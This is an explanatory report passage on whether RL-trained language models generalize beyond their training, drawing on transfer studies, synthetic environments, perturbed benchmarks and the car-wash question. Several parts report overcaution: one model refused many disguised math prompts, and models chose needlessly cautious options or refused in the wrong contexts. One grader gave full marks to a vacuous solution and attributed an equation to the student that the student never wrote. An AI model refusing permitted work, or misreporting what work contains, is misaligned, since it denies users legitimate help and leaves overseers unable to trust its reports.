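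Training on harder problems improved scores in the subject being trained but sometimes lowered them in others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on difficult math problems instead of the full range, it scored 21.7% rather than 15.8% on AIME, a math competition. On HumanEval, a set of fairly easy coding problems, it scored 73.1% rather than 82.3%.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing 18 publicly available models with their pre-RL versions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subjects. To control for differences in how developers had trained the models, the researchers also trained three versions of a 1.5B model, one on math, one on code and one on questions that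 depend on knowledge. None improved significantly overall outside its own subject.

Practice in math helped with coding, but practice in math or coding didn't help with law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues suggest that math and code share a structured style of reasoning that the other subjects lack.

### What each study means by generalization

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "generalization", which covers everything from a slightly harder task to a completely different one:

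| What changes between training and testing | Study | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|
| The difficulty of the task | Xi and colleagues | Easy practice gives 64% to 94% of the gain from hard practice |
| A rule of the task, or how it looks | Chu and colleagues | Gains of 3 to 61 points |
| The subject of a question | Huan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | Often good between math and code, weaker for logic puzzles, law and medicine |
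| The tools, actions and goals | Xi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | An average change between +3 and −4 points |

Skills mostly transfer less well as the test becomes less like the training. If a company trains an agent to match invoices to orders in one accounting program, these results suggest that the agent would probably handle longer invoices and might handle a new layout. The company shouldn't assume that the training will also make the agent better at booking travel.

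The studies also use different points of comparison. Chu and Huan mainly compare how well RL and fine-tuning transfer, while Xi and Liu compare the model before and after RL. RL could transfer better than fine-tuning and still leave a model worse than before, if fine-tuning would have made it even worse. The claims that RL generalizes better than fine-tuning and that it generalizes poorly can therefore both be true.

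### Training in many environments at once

Leading developers train each model in many environments, so the more relevant question for their models is whether that variety produces skills that carry over to new environments.

In the six-domain study, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on a mix of 3,000 problems from each domain. It matched or beat models trained on a single domain. They then did larger training runs on all 92,000 problems. The 32B model from these runs scored 45.2% on logic grid puzzles, which were part of its training, while two other 32B models whose reinforcement learning was mainly on math scored about 1%.

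Training on the six domains produced a model that was good at those domains, but results on two other benchmarks showed only modest signs of broader improvement. On IFEval, which tests following instructions, the broadly trained 32B model scored 55.5% and one of the math models scored 55.3%. On LiveBench, a mixed benchmark, the broadly trained model led by 34.3% to 28.8%. The 7B version scored below the best comparable model on both benchmarks.

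#### Synthetic environments

AI companies now use many more than six domains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for a leading Chinese open model, describes RL on about 85,000 agent tasks. Most involved searching the web or repairing code. Another 4,417 of the tasks came from 1,827 environments that an AI agent had built without human help.

To build one, the agent chose a type of task, such as planning a trip, and filled a database with relevant information from the internet. It wrote tools for searching the database. Then it invented a simple task, wrote one program to solve it and another to check the answer, and made the task harder step by step. One finished task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A valid plan is hard to find but quick for a program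 to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

RL on these synthetic tasks alone improved the model's scores on outside benchmarks of tool use. This is better evidence of transfer than the small studies provide, because the model was much more capable to begin with and nobody had built the environments to match individual benchmarks. But the benchmarks are similar to the environments, since both give the model a list of functions and a goal that requires calling several of them in the right order. The result shows that skill at using tools carries over to unfamiliar tools, but it doesn't show transfer to other kinds of work.

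The finished model's scores were also uneven. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 80.3% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, but 45.9% on MCP-Universe and 38.0% on MCP-Mark, two other tests of tool use. Broad practice with tools therefore hadn't made the model dependable with all of them. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gaps between these scores don't measure how much the skill failed to transfer.

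#### Newer work in 2026

Other groups have since built environments in similar ways. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an open-source system that generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database, and an RL run that used 1,024 copies at every step. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) argues that a lack of varied tasks and stable environments holds back small agents more than researchers have recognized. Its tasks omit some of the information the agent needs, so the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. They also forbid some actions, such as restarting the system while repairing a database. Both features imitate parts of real jobs that simplified benchmarks leave out.

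*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes environments that are closer to real work, based on complaints and failures submitted by DeepSeek employees. For coding, DeepSeek selected sessions from employees and outside partners in which the task was very complex or the model had done badly. Several agents attempt each new task, and another agent looks for factual errors, grading that doesn't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.

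This should make the model better at the work those employees do. It also makes transfer harder to measure, because each failure that DeepSeek turns into an environment moves a task from the held-out set to the training set. If the next model succeeds at that task, an outsider can't tell whether it generalizes better or was trained on the task.

Training on a broad range of tasks can also help without RL. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 office tasks from 612 occupations and fine-tuned three models on a stronger model's solutions. The largest, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 879 to 1565 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark that rates professional work on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, this gap means the fine-tuned model would win about 98% of direct comparisons with the original. All three models also improved on three other benchmarks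 of professional work.

Fine-tuning did badly in the transfer studies, but the researchers in those studies had fine-tuned models on only one game or one subject. With 612 occupations in the training set, few kinds of work in a professional benchmark are new to the model. Fine-tuning's reputation for generalizing poorly may therefore come partly from narrow examples. The quality of the solutions also mattered, and using a better teacher model added 235 points on the same tasks.

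### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, and their developers train them for longer on many more tasks. Extrapolating from the small models could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well skills carry over in the commercial ones.

Model size made little consistent difference to transfer within the range researchers have tested. In Xi's study, the held-out gain was almost the same at 3B and 7B. Cheng and colleagues found very similar transfer patterns at 7B and 32B. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that held-in gains grew more with size than held-out gains did.

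There are exceptions, including a large one. Three of the models in Hu and colleagues' comparison came from the Absolute Zero project, which trained coding models of different sizes by the same method. Outside coding, the 7B version lost 23.3 points and the 14B version gained 24.3. A difference that large may be due more to a quirk of the 7B model, such as failing to answer in the right format, than to a general effect of size. Still, a trend line fitted to such erratic results is a poor basis for predicting what happens in models a hundred times the size.

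How much carries over also depends on what the model can do before training. A small model that scores 29% in an online shop has many basic skills to learn, and some of them, like writing a sensible search query, will be useful elsewhere. A frontier model already has those skills, so further training may teach it skills more specific to the environment. But a model that knows more may also find more connections between an old task and a new one. We can't tell from the small experiments which effect is stronger.

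Many of the results also come from a single family of models, Qwen, which Xi, Huan and Cheng all used. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which RL with random or wrong rewards improved math scores, and the effect was much stronger in Qwen than in other models. A rise in a Qwen model's math score after training on logic puzzles therefore doesn't prove that logic skills transferred to math. The Llama experiments avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Chu's model adapted well to new rules, while Liu's got worse in new environments.

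The biggest difference between these studies and commercial practice is their narrow training. Training a model for 150 steps on household chores alone does nothing to maintain its shopping skills, whereas a developer that mixes shopping, coding and office work in the same run keeps rewarding all three. The losses in Liu's study are therefore probably larger than a frontier model's would be. The very small benefit of a second environment in Xi's study is harder to discount, but it is weak evidence about the effect of training on 2,000 environments.

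To test whether skills carry over, a developer could set aside whole categories of work, such as everything involving spreadsheets, and train copies of a large model in 10, 100 and 1,000 of the remaining environments. If scores on the excluded categories kept rising with the number of environments, training in more environments would be producing general skill. If those scores leveled off while scores on the trained categories continued to rise, each new job would need its own training. The experiment would be expensive, and a company might not want to publish a list of what its training covers.

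The evidence from small models applies directly to some employers. A company that trains an open 7B model by RL on its own refund process is running almost the same experiment as Xi and Liu. It should expect the model to improve greatly at refunds, and should retest it on all its other tasks, including those that seem unrelated. If a score has fallen, a sensible first remedy is to mix some of those other tasks into the training, since the model trained on all five of Xi's environments together did well in every one.

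## Telling poor generalization from gaps in training

When researchers train a small model by RL on one task, it usually improves a great deal on that task and only a little on others. Developers train leading models on far more kinds of task, so those experiments don't settle why leading models still fail at some jobs. Some researchers think models learn narrowly, so developers will have to train every new skill. Others think models fail at tasks where they had too little training, and that training on a wider range of tasks will fix this.

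### The case for each position

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered obvious. He argued that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. On this view, a shortage of data can't be the main problem. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review, also blames the way language models learn. People are curious and intervene in the world to find things out, while a language model passively predicts the next word. Her description fits pretraining better than RL, in which a model acts and training depends on the results.

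In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the best case for wider training. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could often do a new task from a few examples in the prompt, often better than models fine-tuned for it. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the earlier stage, with few environments and brittle results. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce a similar jump.

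They also estimate how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each, a person would need roughly six years without a break to do them all. RL on the scale of a leading pretraining run would need tasks that take a person around 10,000 years, comparable to the labor that went into the video game GTA V. To get that many tasks, they propose that models rebuild existing programs from detailed specifications, because a grader can check whether the copy behaves like the original. They concede that this work is artificial and doubt that it would produce competent managers. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments and would profit if they were right.

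Barnett and colleagues agree with Sutskever that skills learned through current RL transfer poorly, but they expect more varied training to fix this. Since they wrote, DeepSeek has trained a model in more than 1,800 synthetic environments, and leading models have improved steeply on paid work. We would expect such progress if they are right, but models could also have improved only because their training covered more tasks, without generalizing any better.

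### How coverage and transfer interact

Suppose a company has 100 kinds of task, and a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at each. Twenty of the kinds resemble public benchmarks, and training in matching environments raises the model's success on those to 90%. If a tenth of that 50-point gain carries over, success on the other 80 kinds rises to 45%, and the average over all 100 is 54%. If half carries over, success on the other kinds rises to 65% and the average is 70%, but the benchmark score is 90% in both cases.

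More generally:

average = b + g × [c + (1 − c) × t]

Here b is the success rate before training, g is the gain on the tasks that training covers, c is the share of task kinds covered, and t is the share of the gain that carries over to the rest. With b at 40% and g at 50 points, the average is:

| Task kinds covered | t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 54% | 70% | 90% |
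| 60% | 70% | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With perfect transfer, uneven coverage would do no harm. With full coverage, nobody would notice that transfer was weak.

Better transfer also makes wider training coverage less valuable, and vice versa. Covering ten more kinds of task raises the average by 4.5 points if t is 0.1, but by only 2.5 points if t is 0.5. A developer whose models transfer poorly therefore has more reason to buy environments, and once it has bought many, it has less to gain from research on generalization.

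The company can't tell from its average whether the problem is poor generalization or gaps in training. A model with 60% coverage and a t of 0.1 averages 72%, and one with 20% coverage and a t of 0.5 averages 70%. The difference appears only on the uncovered tasks, where the first model succeeds 45% of the time and the second 65%. The company would have to know which tasks the training covered to make that comparison.

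The formula also treats t as one fixed number, but in practice skills carry over better to similar tasks than to distant ones. Barnett and colleagues in effect predict that t will rise as c rises.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

Outsiders can be fairly sure that training covered the best-known benchmark problems. Researchers can therefore change these problems in ways that wouldn't make them harder for a person and see whether the model's score falls. If it does, the model may have learned something narrower than the skill being tested.

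Early studies found that altering test problems lowered models' scores. In 2023, Shi and colleagues did this by inserting irrelevant sentences into grade-school word problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues cut accuracy by over 30% in 2024 by reordering the facts. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes the same weakness in theory-of-mind tests, which ask, for example, what a character wrongly believes. Minor changes in phrasing drastically lowered performance, and newer models that pass the standard tests can still fail altered ones.

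The kiwi problem that Mitchell describes comes from GSM-Symbolic, the best-known work of this kind, which Apple researchers released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Adding a clause could lower scores much more, and *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports some drops above 60%.

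*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the names-and-numbers test on 20 of those models. Fifty versions of one question share much of its difficulty, so they aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, the paper found a significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, so part of the loss came from harder arithmetic. When the researchers reformatted the worked examples in the prompt, five of the eight no longer showed a significant change in any of the four new formats. The paper didn't retest the versions with irrelevant clauses, so the kiwi result still stands for the models of that time.

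#### What newer models lose

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, went further and changed the story as well. A problem about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumor, with the same calculation and answer. They tested mostly 2025 models, and these are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change to the problems | GPT-5, medium reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
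|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| New names and numbers | −1.3 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| New story | −2.6 | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| New names, numbers and story | −7.6 | −6.7 | −9.7 |

A memorized answer is wrong once the numbers change, so a loss of one to three points means these models were mostly solving the problems. The larger losses in the bottom row are harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues first tried their rewritten problems on three other models and threw out many that looked easy. An ordinary change of story would therefore cause smaller losses than these.

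Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised the text of problems from the AIME math competition without changing the mathematics. They wrote the problems backward, wound the text around a rectangle, or alternated the words with those of a different problem. Every prompt included instructions for undoing the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Five open-weight models did worse, with average accuracy losses of up to 54% and complete failure on some disguises. Developers are unlikely to have trained their models on much competition math disguised in these ways, so the success of the two leading models is decent evidence of generalization.

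Some of the open-weight models' failures may have causes other than poor generalization or gaps in training. Golikov and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so a model could fail because decoding used up its tokens. They also had models solve several ordinary problems in one reply, and the open-weight models did worse on the last problem when more problems came before it. They attribute this to earlier reasoning interfering with a model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which earlier words matter. If they are right, some failures come from a model's architecture, and more training environments or better transfer between tasks might not remove them.

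Another check is to compare a model's performance on material from before and after its training ended. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones. *RoboBugBench* (2026) made a similar comparison with three recent models repairing robot software. They fixed 10 of 33 cases in which the human repair was old enough to have been in their training data, and 20 of the other 66. Both rates are 30%, so possible exposure to the repair had no visible effect. But the 33 cases come from only 11 bugs, each tried by three models, and an advantage of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

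Altered problems once provided strong evidence that models learn narrowly, at least in elementary math, but the evidence is much weaker for today's leading models. Developers may have fixed the weakness by training on variations, since researchers publish their altered problems and anyone can generate more. A model whose training covered the variations would get the same scores as one that had learned the underlying skill.

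### The car-wash question

When a failure becomes famous, developers can train it away, and researchers can then test whether the fix also works on similar questions.

The question that Karpathy cited, whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, began as a Mastodon post in February 2026. All four assistants that its author tried recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Within days, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test by the software company Opper. Only 11 of the 53 models answered "drive" on a single attempt. Over ten attempts each, five models were always right, 15 were sometimes right and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar had first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded that the user should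 walk. Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% chose to drive.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether models could handle related questions. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, each with an obvious choice and a more troublesome one. In one version, a requirement that the question doesn't state makes the troublesome choice necessary. In the other, a tiny edit removes the requirement. A person moving a couch has to allow for its weight, for example, but someone moving a lamp doesn't. A model could get every question with a requirement right by always choosing the cautious option, so the researchers calculated selectivity:

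S = p(cautious choice when the requirement applies) − p(cautious choice when it doesn't)

S is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit and 0 for one that ignores it. These are results from July 2026. The first column covers only the 16 scenarios of the car-wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination:

| Model | Correct on car-wash type | Cautious when required, all types | Cautious when not required | Selectivity |
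|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The people who checked the scenarios had a selectivity of about 0.87, though that figure is optimistic because the researchers dropped scenarios on which people disagreed.

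Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Opper's runs, four days after the original post, so its developer can hardly have trained it on the viral question. It then got every scenario of the same type right, which is good evidence that it had learned something broader than one answer. But it was too cautious. When nothing required the troublesome option, it chose that option almost twice as often as the human raters did.

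GPT-5.4 missed about half of the car-wash-type questions several months after the original spread across the internet. Whatever its training contained about car washes, the model didn't learn a general rule that an object has to be present before anyone can work on it. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

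Neither result quite tests a repair, which would require a developer to train a model on the original question and publish its scores on close variants before and after training. If the trained model answered "drive" for the car wash but told people to walk to the tire shop, the repair would have been narrow.

Li and colleagues also tested how seven open-weight models weigh the two considerations by asking about car washes 10 meters to 100 kilometers away, where driving is always correct. Six of the models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Their preferences followed nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, except that the car wash made driving somewhat more likely at every distance. The models had apparently learned that needing the car favors driving, but they weighed that need against the short distance instead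 of treating it as a requirement.

#### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't apply

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that models often go along with impossible plans despite knowing the fact that rules them out. Thin pretraining would be a more natural explanation if the models lacked that knowledge, for example if they didn't know that a car wash needs a car. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and added numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, refused to go along with 54.8% of them. The requests were selected because they had made a model fail, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversation. When later asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models could often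 supply it. Some noticed the problem while working and carried on with the plan.

Whether a model uses what it knows can depend on the wording around the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only a short procedure for structured reasoning. When the same procedure was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

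Wu and colleagues also report that simple prompts fix much of the problem. But all of their requests are impossible, so a prompt that makes a model treat every request as suspect would raise its score. Li's team scored prompts on both versions of each scenario, and only one of 12 prompt-model combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, which was small.

So the models failed to use facts that were in their training, which counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation. A more careful version could still be right, because RL may have given models plenty of practice at calculating and comparing costs but very little at noticing that a plan can't work.

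Excessive caution suggests that a lesson can also carry over too far, a problem both positions tend to overlook. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched leading models for behaviors they use in the wrong context, such as refusing a request, and attributes them to post-training data. The errors were systematic. Prompts that triggered one usually did so in tens of percent of attempts, and rewording them reduced the rate only slightly. A higher t would not help with these errors, because the model needs to learn where a lesson stops applying.

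### Solving problems and judging solutions

Someone who can solve a math problem can usually tell whether another person's solution makes sense. If a model's skill at solving carried over in the same way, training it to solve problems would also make it a good grader.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to math problems and kept the right answer but spoiled the reasoning by removing a fact from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or substituting a circular argument. A grader who only solves the problem and compares answers will miss all of these flaws.

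Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but OpenAI's o1 recognized only 25.2% of the spoiled solutions as flawed. GPT-5 recognized 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83.4%. A group of 195 American adults solved 80.8% of their problems and caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, a higher share than most of the models caught.

A student's answer to a question about toy cars and trucks appealed to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and never worked anything out. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and its explanation included an equation wrongly attributed to the student.

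Sun and colleagues trace much of the problem to models judging reasoning by whether its final answer is correct. When they replaced the internal representation of a correct final answer with that of an incorrect one in four open-weight models, the models' verdict on the reasoning often changed. RL typically rewards only the right answer, so it does little to train a separate skill of checking the steps.

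The skill seems to have carried over only partly to a related task because training didn't cover that task. But training a model to judge individual steps may not fix this. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, failed in similar ways on the spoiled solutions. Perhaps the bad steps in their training mostly led to wrong answers, so they too learned to look for wrong answers.

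The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the people worked only on grade-school problems while the models also had harder ones. People did little better than chance when a step was missing, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements about how much a solution must spell out. The rise from 25% for o1 to 83% for Fable 5 shows that the gap can shrink quickly. Developers haven't said whether they trained the newer models to grade or the skill developed along with other skills.

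The result suggests that employers shouldn't let a model approve work just because it can do that work well. It is safer to plant a few flawed documents with correct conclusions and count how many the model catches.

### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that experts had failed to prove for years. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the models can't have memorized them. This shows that a model can do more than repeat what its training contained.

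It's harder to judge how far the models went beyond their training. A proof that combines published techniques in a new order requires less generalization than one that invents a technique, but both require some, since a model has to recognize which of thousands of known ideas apply to an unsolved problem. Mathematicians can assess how much by reading the proof and comparing it with earlier work.

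The proofs don't help much in choosing between the two positions. Pretraining and RL both cover mathematics heavily, so we would expect success there first under either position. Someone who thinks models succeed where training is extensive can cite mathematics as the best example, and someone who thinks they learn narrowly can reply that mathematics is the narrow area. But that reply is weaker if proving a famous conjecture counts as the same skill as solving practice problems, because a "narrow" skill can then be very broad.

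A model also needs to prove a theorem only once, because a proof checker can discard the failed attempts. A model that succeeded on one attempt in a thousand would help a mathematics department greatly, but a model that processed invoices correctly at that rate would be useless.

A system may also have trained on the same problem it later solved, which Wei noted is possible in scientific discovery. The result would be impressive but would require little transfer from other problems. A developer could make its model's proofs much better evidence of generalization by publishing how many open problems it tried, how many attempts each took, and whether it trained the model on any of them.

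GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that helped solve long-open problems, also accepted the circular argument about toy trucks. Both tasks are mathematics, and the second is far easier for a person. A model can therefore generalize very well to some tasks within a subject and poorly to others.

### How much training a new skill needs

A learner that generalizes well should need less practice for each new skill, because it can reuse what it already knows. Researchers could measure this by counting how many tasks a model attempts before it reaches, say, 80% success in an unfamiliar environment.

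Models seem to need a lot of practice by human standards. The diligent student in Sutskever's example practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while a person would have needed about 50,000 hours to do DeepSeek-R1's math problems. The comparison is loose, because R1 learned mathematics in general and a student doesn't work through 600,000 problems. It also leaves out the model's pretraining and the student's childhood.

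Whether each new skill takes less training than the last would be more informative than the total amount of training. If Barnett and colleagues are right, a model trained in 1,000 varied environments should master the next one with much less training than a model trained in ten, and eventually from a few examples in the prompt. If models learn narrowly, each new skill should take about as much training as the last. In Xi's experiments with pairs of environments, earlier training didn't improve the final score, but the experiments used a small model and didn't focus on how quickly it learned.

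Mechanize's plan might succeed without showing which view is right. If developers divided 10,000 years of practice evenly among the roughly 14,000 skills in Europe's ESCO classification, each skill would get about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. A model with that much practice in every skill could be very useful even if practice in one skill didn't improve any other.

### The argument from human learning

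Sutskever argues that models have a basic flaw in how they learn, and he starts with the abilities people may have inherited through evolution. People see and move extremely well, but evolution may have built in much of this ability because their ancestors needed it for hundreds of millions of years. He recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had seen little of the world. A teenager therefore already has a very good visual system before starting ten hours of driving practice.

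Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them from little data and use them robustly. Sutskever concludes that people learn well because of some general principle, and not mainly because of built-in knowledge about particular subjects. Since people have this ability, he thinks a machine could have it too.

Patel first responded that models already outdo the average person at language, mathematics and coding. But that compares how much models and people can do after training, while Sutskever's claim is about how well they learn. He and Patel agreed that people learn better.

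A better reply is that evolution could have prepared people for mathematics without selecting for it. Mathematics students use some of the same abilities that let our ancestors track quantities, find their way home, plan and talk. People then designed notation, programming languages and school courses to suit human minds. A child who learns algebra uses tools that generations of teachers have adapted for children, so learning it quickly doesn't prove that the child has a better general method of learning.

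The argument may also overstate how robust people are. In the grading experiment, adults got about one in five grade-school problems wrong, and more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey chose to walk to the car wash. People who program dependably are a minority who chose programming and practiced it for years, and part of their reliability comes from the kind of long, specialized practice that Sutskever considers a sign of weakness in models.

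It is also hard to compare how much data people and models learn from. A teenager has read very little compared with a model but has had years of sight, sound and physical feedback, and there is no agreed way to convert those into pages of text. Sutskever himself raised the possibility that human neurons do more computation than scientists think, in which case people may learn better partly because they have more computing power.

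These replies weaken his explanation more than his observation. People learn to program from far fewer examples than models practice on, and a model that learned as people do would need fewer environments. But the comparison doesn't rule out that developers can make up for slow learning with more practice. If an airline's booking agent handles real customers well, it doesn't matter to the airline that the agent needed a million simulated ones to learn. Slow learning would be a problem if the airline changed its fare rules every month and the agent needed another million simulated customers each time.

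### Why "it was not in the training data" is hard to test

Like Karpathy's idea that models do well where "labs care", the coverage explanation can fit any result after the fact, because one can always say that training lacked the kinds of task a model fails at and included those it succeeds at. Critics of the models can likewise dismiss any success as practice on something similar. Sutskever acknowledged part of this difficulty when he told Patel that a model might make a mistake because the pretraining data happened to support one thing less than another.

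Outsiders can already check some of this. If a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for a benchmark question. If not, they can hide part of the question and see whether the model fills it in, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes. Like other contamination tests, these methods can detect training on particular questions but not training on similar tasks, which is the point in dispute.

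Publishing the data wouldn't be enough without a definition of "similar". Any large collection of text includes car washes, short walks and advice about driving, but it may not include anyone asking whether to walk to a car wash. Researchers could disagree about whether that question is covered or new. They would have to agree on a measure of similarity and apply it to the test questions before seeing how the model does.

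A useful disclosure could leave out the tasks themselves. A developer could list each kind of environment it used, the number of tasks, how it graded them and when it added them. It would also note which ones it had built in response to a public failure. With that list, researchers could write new tasks at increasing distances from the training and predict the results in advance:

| What researchers find | What it would suggest |
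|---|---|
| Success drops as soon as a task differs slightly from those on the list | Models learn narrowly |
| Success stays high on moderately different tasks and falls only on remote ones | Failures at work come mainly from gaps in training |
| Success drops less steeply in models trained on more kinds of task | Variety improves generalization, as Barnett and colleagues predict |
| The model fails even on tasks that the training covered heavily | Neither explanation is enough, and the grading or the architecture may be at fault |

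A company that wants to keep such a list from competitors could let an independent auditor examine it in confidence and publish only the results. More easily, it could announce before training that it will leave out a few kinds of task, such as reconciling freight bills or planning deliveries. Anyone could then test the finished model on those tasks and interpret the results without guessing whether the training had included them.
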